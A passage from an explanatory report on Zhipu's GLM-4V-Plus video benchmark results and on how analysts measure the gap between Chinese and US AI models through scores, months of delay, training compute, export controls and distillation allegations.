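| Summarising | 32.8 | 34.5 | 46.6 |
| Overall | 38.3 | 34.7 | 41.3 |

GLM-4V-Plus's biggest lead over GPT-4o is in locating moments in a video, as expected of a model trained on timestamps. Its overall lead is 3.6 points, about twice the standard error. Both models score close to the 25% expected from guessing and far below the 94.4% that people scored.

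There is little sign that Wang and colleagues biased the test towards their own product. Two open models, Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL2-40B, beat GLM-4V-Plus, and the much smaller Kangaroo tied with it. Wang and colleagues also removed questions that GPT-4 and GLM-4 both answered correctly without seeing the video. This made the test much harder for models that rely on plausible guesses. LLaVA-NeXT, an open video model, dropped from 48.9 to 32.2, for example.

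The set-up is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GLM-4V-Plus a fixed number of frames per video, "such as 32 or 96", but didn't say how many each model got. Thirty-two frames from a 68-minute video are about two minutes apart. On LVBench's June 2024 leaderboard, GPT-4o had only ten frames and scored 27.0. It later scored 34.7, most likely because it was given more frames, and that rise is twice the size of GLM-4V-Plus's lead. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 33.1, had a different problem. It gave an answer outside the four options 20.9% of the time, for instance that none of them was correct.

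Later models have scored much higher. The tracking site LLM Stats lists Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 75.9% on *LVBench*, about twice the score of either GLM-4V-Plus or GPT-4o.

### An independent test from Yale

In *MMVU*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on specialist videos, such as chemical reactions and medical procedures. Their 67 annotators took concepts from textbooks in 27 subjects, looked for videos that illustrated them, and wrote questions that require both the video and knowledge of the field. The team removed the sound, avoided clips with a lot of on-screen text, and had a second expert check that no question could be answered from its wording alone or from a single frame.

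GLM-4V-Plus scored 56.2% on the 2,000 test questions and the August 2024 GPT-4o scored 66.7%, a gap of about seven times the standard error. Zhao and colleagues list GLM-4V-Plus as a January 2025 release, so the version they tested was several months newer than both the launch version and that GPT-4o. It trailed GPT-4o by about 15 points in science and healthcare and by six or seven in engineering and the humanities. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-4o mini also scored higher than GLM-4V-Plus, at 61.5%.

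GLM-4V-Plus still finished ahead of every open model in the study, including Qwen2-VL-72B, which scored 53.2% and had beaten it on LVBench. It also did better than people working from memory, who scored 49.7%. With books and the internet, they reached 86.8%.

GLM-4V-Plus did best on questions about what was visible and worst on those that required expertise, a weakness that appears in both its MMVU and MMMU scores. When Zhao and colleagues examined the mistakes of four other models, including GPT-4o, they found a similar pattern, tracing 47% to missing or misused specialist knowledge and 18% to errors of perception. Zhipu evidently considered MMVU a fair test, since *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), its report on two later models, includes it among 42 benchmarks, along with MVBench and LVBench.

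### What customers could use

In its launch text, as reposted by Laoyaoba, Zhipu promised that GLM-4V-Plus would become China's first general video-understanding API, a service that developers can call from their own programs, once it was on the company's platform. KrASIA found that the platform did not yet accept video uploads, so customers could not use it at launch to try video understanding, where the model had its most striking scores. KrASIA also described the model turning a screenshot of Zhipu's homepage into HTML, the code of a web page, a skill that none of the tests in the launch tables measured.

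Video input arrived later. Zhipu AI's *编辑视频* ("Editing video"), an undated guide for developers, shows a program sending GLM-4V-Plus a clip of a purple parrot on a balcony. The model describes the scene and, when asked, rewrites the description with a white parrot. The developer then passes the new text to the video generator CogVideoX. The guide warns that users must write in English because the model does not accept Chinese instructions, even though the launch table listed both languages. Zhipu AI's *GLM-5V-Turbo* describes a much later model that takes video as a standard input alongside images and files.

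GLM-4V-Plus gave written answers to questions about images and recorded clips. The "video call" in the Qingyan app was a separate product, and Zhipu did not say which model ran it, so the reporter's experience with the bag of coffee is not evidence for or against GLM-4V-Plus.

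## What did the launch show about the gap between Chinese and US models?

In August 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus came within a few per cent of GPT-4o, about three and a half months after OpenAI released it. Two weeks later, on 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview and the gap widened again. Since then, Chinese developers have mostly been close behind US models that were already a few months old.

Analysts measure the gap by comparing scores on a single date, counting the months Chinese developers need to match a given US model, or comparing training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. These measures can give very different impressions of the same two models.

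### Scores before and after o1-preview

SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that tests models on Chinese-language tasks, found that the best international model led the best Chinese one by 30.12% in May 2023 and by 1.29% in August 2024, the month GLM-4-Plus launched. The lead rose to about 8% after o1 came out. SuperCLUE's October 2024 report appears in translation in *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

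o1-preview was a reasoning model, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its advantage was largest on SuperCLUE's hard test, which covers advanced reasoning and precise instructions. GLM-4-Plus was the best Chinese model there with 51.09, but o1-preview scored 64.89, so Zhipu's model reached 79% of its score. Against GPT-4o, it had reached at least 96% on every language test in Zhipu's launch table.

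One of SuperCLUE's example questions concerns a company that wants as many people as possible at a conference on a budget of 1,000,000 yuan. The rent per square metre rises in proportion to the number of attendees, $p$, and each attendee also costs $c$ yuan in food and drink. If the hall has $A$ square metres and $k$ is the constant of proportion, the total cost is $kpA + cp$. The company can therefore afford

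$$p = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{kA + c}$$

people, unless the hall holds fewer. The algebra is short, but the model has to extract it from a wordy description, remember the capacity limit, and use Lagrange multipliers because the question asks for them. A model that drafts and checks its work first has an obvious advantage.

Whether o1-preview belongs in the comparison is debatable, since it uses much more computation on each answer. Zhipu had claimed parity with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's September release doesn't make that claim false. But measuring how far China was behind requires a comparison with the best US model available, and GPT-4o was the best only briefly. The 1.29% figure also probably favors Chinese models, because SuperCLUE tests in Chinese.

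### Months of delay

GLM-4-Plus came out three and a half months after GPT-4o, but Zhipu was that far behind only if its model fully matched GPT-4o. On MMLU and MATH, GLM-4-Plus scored just above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and below GPT-4o, and Arena voters rated it level with that version of GPT-4 Turbo in longer conversations. Measured from the release of that version, Zhipu was about four and a half months behind.

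The blogger scaling01 writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the delay between Chinese and US models is hard to measure because scores jump between releases, so a Chinese model rarely has a US match with exactly the same score. Counting from the US model just below it in score overstates the delay, and counting from the one just above understates it. The blogger prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models. For GLM-4-Plus, the two counts are close, so the choice matters little.

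01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, gave a similar estimate in October 2024, when the company's Yi-Lightning model passed the May version of GPT-4o in Chatbot Arena. Counting from GPT-4o's release, Lee told TMTPost that 01.AI was "only 5 months behind". The votes came from outside the company, but Lee was promoting a new product, and he compared it with GPT-4o when o1-preview had been out for a month.

Yi-Lightning also did better with voters than on academic benchmarks. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), which has the model tied for sixth in the voting with Grok-2 from Elon Musk's xAI, acknowledges this "notable disparity". 01.AI thought it probably came from concentrating on practical use. An estimate of the lag between Chinese and US models based on academic benchmarks might well have been longer.

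Lee did not expect the gap to shrink much further. 01.AI had trained on 2,000 GPUs while others were using 100,000, and he thought staying about six months behind would be a good result.

That was a fair forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimates based on GLM-4-Plus and Yi-Lightning are at the short end of that range partly because people made them around the models' launches, when the Chinese developers had just caught up and the gap was smallest.

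Epoch's figures also help to explain why the score gap was so small in August 2024. The group combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). After the first reasoning models appeared, Epoch AI found, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. The score gap is roughly the delay multiplied by the leader's speed:

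$$\text{score gap} \approx \text{delay in years} \times \text{points gained per year}$$

A seven-month lag therefore means a gap of 3.5 points at the slower rate of progress and about 8 at the faster one. This fits the gap in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and the best Chinese models about 145, a lag of a little under eight months at 14 points a year. Zhipu launched GLM-4-Plus at the end of a slow period for US models, so by the same logic, a model a few months behind looked almost level.

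Chinese developers then caught up with the first reasoning models after about their usual delay. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.6. The full o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7 and took longer to match. DeepSeek's May 2025 update was still slightly below that at 141.8, and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed o1 in July with 145.3.

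### Training compute

Neither Zhipu nor OpenAI disclosed how much compute it used for these models, but Epoch AI has published estimates:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 (January 2024) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Model size and amount of data |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Model size and amount of data |

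GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4o look almost identical here, but this is not independent evidence of parity, because Epoch worked backwards from the scores. For each benchmark, it took models with known compute and fitted an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\log C - b)}}$$

where $s$ is the score as a fraction, $C$ is the training compute, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers chosen to fit the data. It then used the curve in reverse, starting from a model's score to find the compute that would normally produce it, and took the median over all the benchmarks it had. Two models with similar scores will always come out with similar compute.

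To check the method, Epoch hid the true compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An error of 2.2 in either direction would put GLM-4-Plus between 1.6 and 7.9 × 10²⁵. The true figure may well be towards the lower end, since the method overestimated compute for all three Chinese models in the check, including DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6.

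The figure for GLM-4, 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, is better supported. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and Zhipu reported ten trillion tokens, so the figure corresponds to a model of about 200 billion parameters. Zhipu may have tripled its compute between January and August 2024, as the table suggests, or much of the improvement may have come from better data and training methods.

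Zhipu's next generation shows how much methods can matter. GLM-4.5, released in mid-2025, is a better model than GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus but used less compute. Epoch estimates that it used 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and labels that estimate "confident". This is little more than a third of the compute for GLM-4 and an eighth of the estimate for GLM-4-Plus.

China as a whole was much further behind in compute than in scores. In January 2025, Epoch AI compared the ten largest training runs in China with the ten largest elsewhere. Since late 2021, compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At that 2.9-fold rate, China would need about two years, and about an eightfold increase in compute, to reach the level others were already at.

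### The gap in 2026

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 describes the gap as "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best US system. But on Epoch's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

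Percentages from different sources are also hard to reconcile. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). If Bloomberg Intelligence used the same scale as Stanford, the gap would have more than tripled between March and May. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October.

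A small percentage gap in ratings can also reflect a clear difference in quality. In the Arena's ratings for longer conversations, the May 2024 version of Zhipu's GLM-4 is only 6% below GPT-4o, but the rating formula implies that GPT-4o would win 61 of every 100 votes between them, excluding ties.

Estimates in months are easier to interpret, though the recent ones are less direct. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch did not compare countries, but many leading Chinese models are open, including Zhipu's, so its estimate gives a rough idea of the gap between Chinese and US models. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the gap could grow to nine months.

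Zhipu's own releases have largely repeated the pattern of 2024. GLM-5, released in February 2026, scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, according to *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier, in November 2025, scored 80.9%. GLM-5's score was 96% of Claude's, and it failed 16% more problems. The difference is about 15 problems, only slightly larger than the standard error, so on this test GLM-5 was as close to its rival as GLM-4-Plus had been to GPT-4o.

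GLM-5.2 went further in June. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*, described it as the first Chinese model in the global top three on a major benchmark. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that it had ranked first in agentic coding, where a model carries out multi-step programming tasks. This gave Zhipu a lead in one important skill for a time, which it never had with GLM-4-Plus.

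GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved mainly through more post-training, according to TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* ("GLM-5.3 is stronger, so why didn't it go viral?"). ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, but lost to it on other cybersecurity tests.

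Zhipu's newest model is GLM-5.4, which it released to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November. It can interpret images and has a context window of a million tokens, about eight times that of GLM-4-Plus. Zhipu had published no benchmark results by then, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). It is therefore too early to say how close the model is to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were at the top of the ECI in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

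### Why Chinese models stay close

Efficient training has the best evidence behind it. Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 with less compute than GLM-4. Lee said that Yi-Lightning's main training run took six weeks and cost a little over US$3 million, or 1% to 2% of what Grok cost. That is about $1.50 per GPU-hour, a believable price. Followers can also save compute by seeing which ideas worked for the leader and skipping many of the failed experiments.

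Export controls gave Zhipu a further reason to economise. On 16 January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the department accused them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, which the department refuses by default. In a statement published by Geopolitechs, Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business.

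The listing came more than four months after GLM-4-Plus, so it had no effect on that model. It also did not stop Zhipu from improving, though computing power has been a problem. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that in February 2026 the company publicly asked for help with a shortage, but they do not connect the shortage to the listing.

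Chinese-made chips may ease such shortages, but they explain little of the narrowing so far. According to TechNode, Zhipu has built a data centre of about one gigawatt that contains only Chinese chips, and part of it is running. However, Epoch AI studied more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu, and concluded that Chinese labs still relied on chips from the US company Nvidia. It also estimated that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

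Some of the closeness could come from developers training with popular benchmarks in mind. This could explain uneven results such as GLM-4V-Plus's low score on MMMU or GLM-5.3's on some security tests, but so could honest specialisation. Usage data give some evidence that the models are useful outside tests. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Chinese companies, including Zhipu, made six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. But the models are also much cheaper, so developers may be choosing them for the price.

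The most contentious explanation is distillation, training one model on another's output. The technique is standard, but US companies' terms restrict it, and it can pass on abilities that cost the original developer far more to create. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Zhipu, of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026).

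NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) lists Z.AI, Zhipu's international name, among six companies that it says extracted data from US models, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It alleges that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens of data from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The accusation bears on recent GLM models but not on GLM-4-Plus, because the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", after the Barcelona launch, and the only date they give for Z.AI is mid-2026.

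Zhipu openly used GPT-4o in 2024 to help write training questions for CogVLM2-Video. GPT-4o may also have been among the unnamed models that generated GLM-4-Plus's synthetic data, but no one has shown that it was.

Distillation affects how to interpret the delay. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish abilities that Chinese companies develop with their own compute, talent and data from those they derive from the US, for instance through distillation or smuggled chips. They ask what would happen to the gap if US companies slowed down. Two Chinese companies could both be four months behind today, but the one that learned mostly from US models would soon run out of better models to learn from, while the one with its own methods and chips could overtake the US companies.
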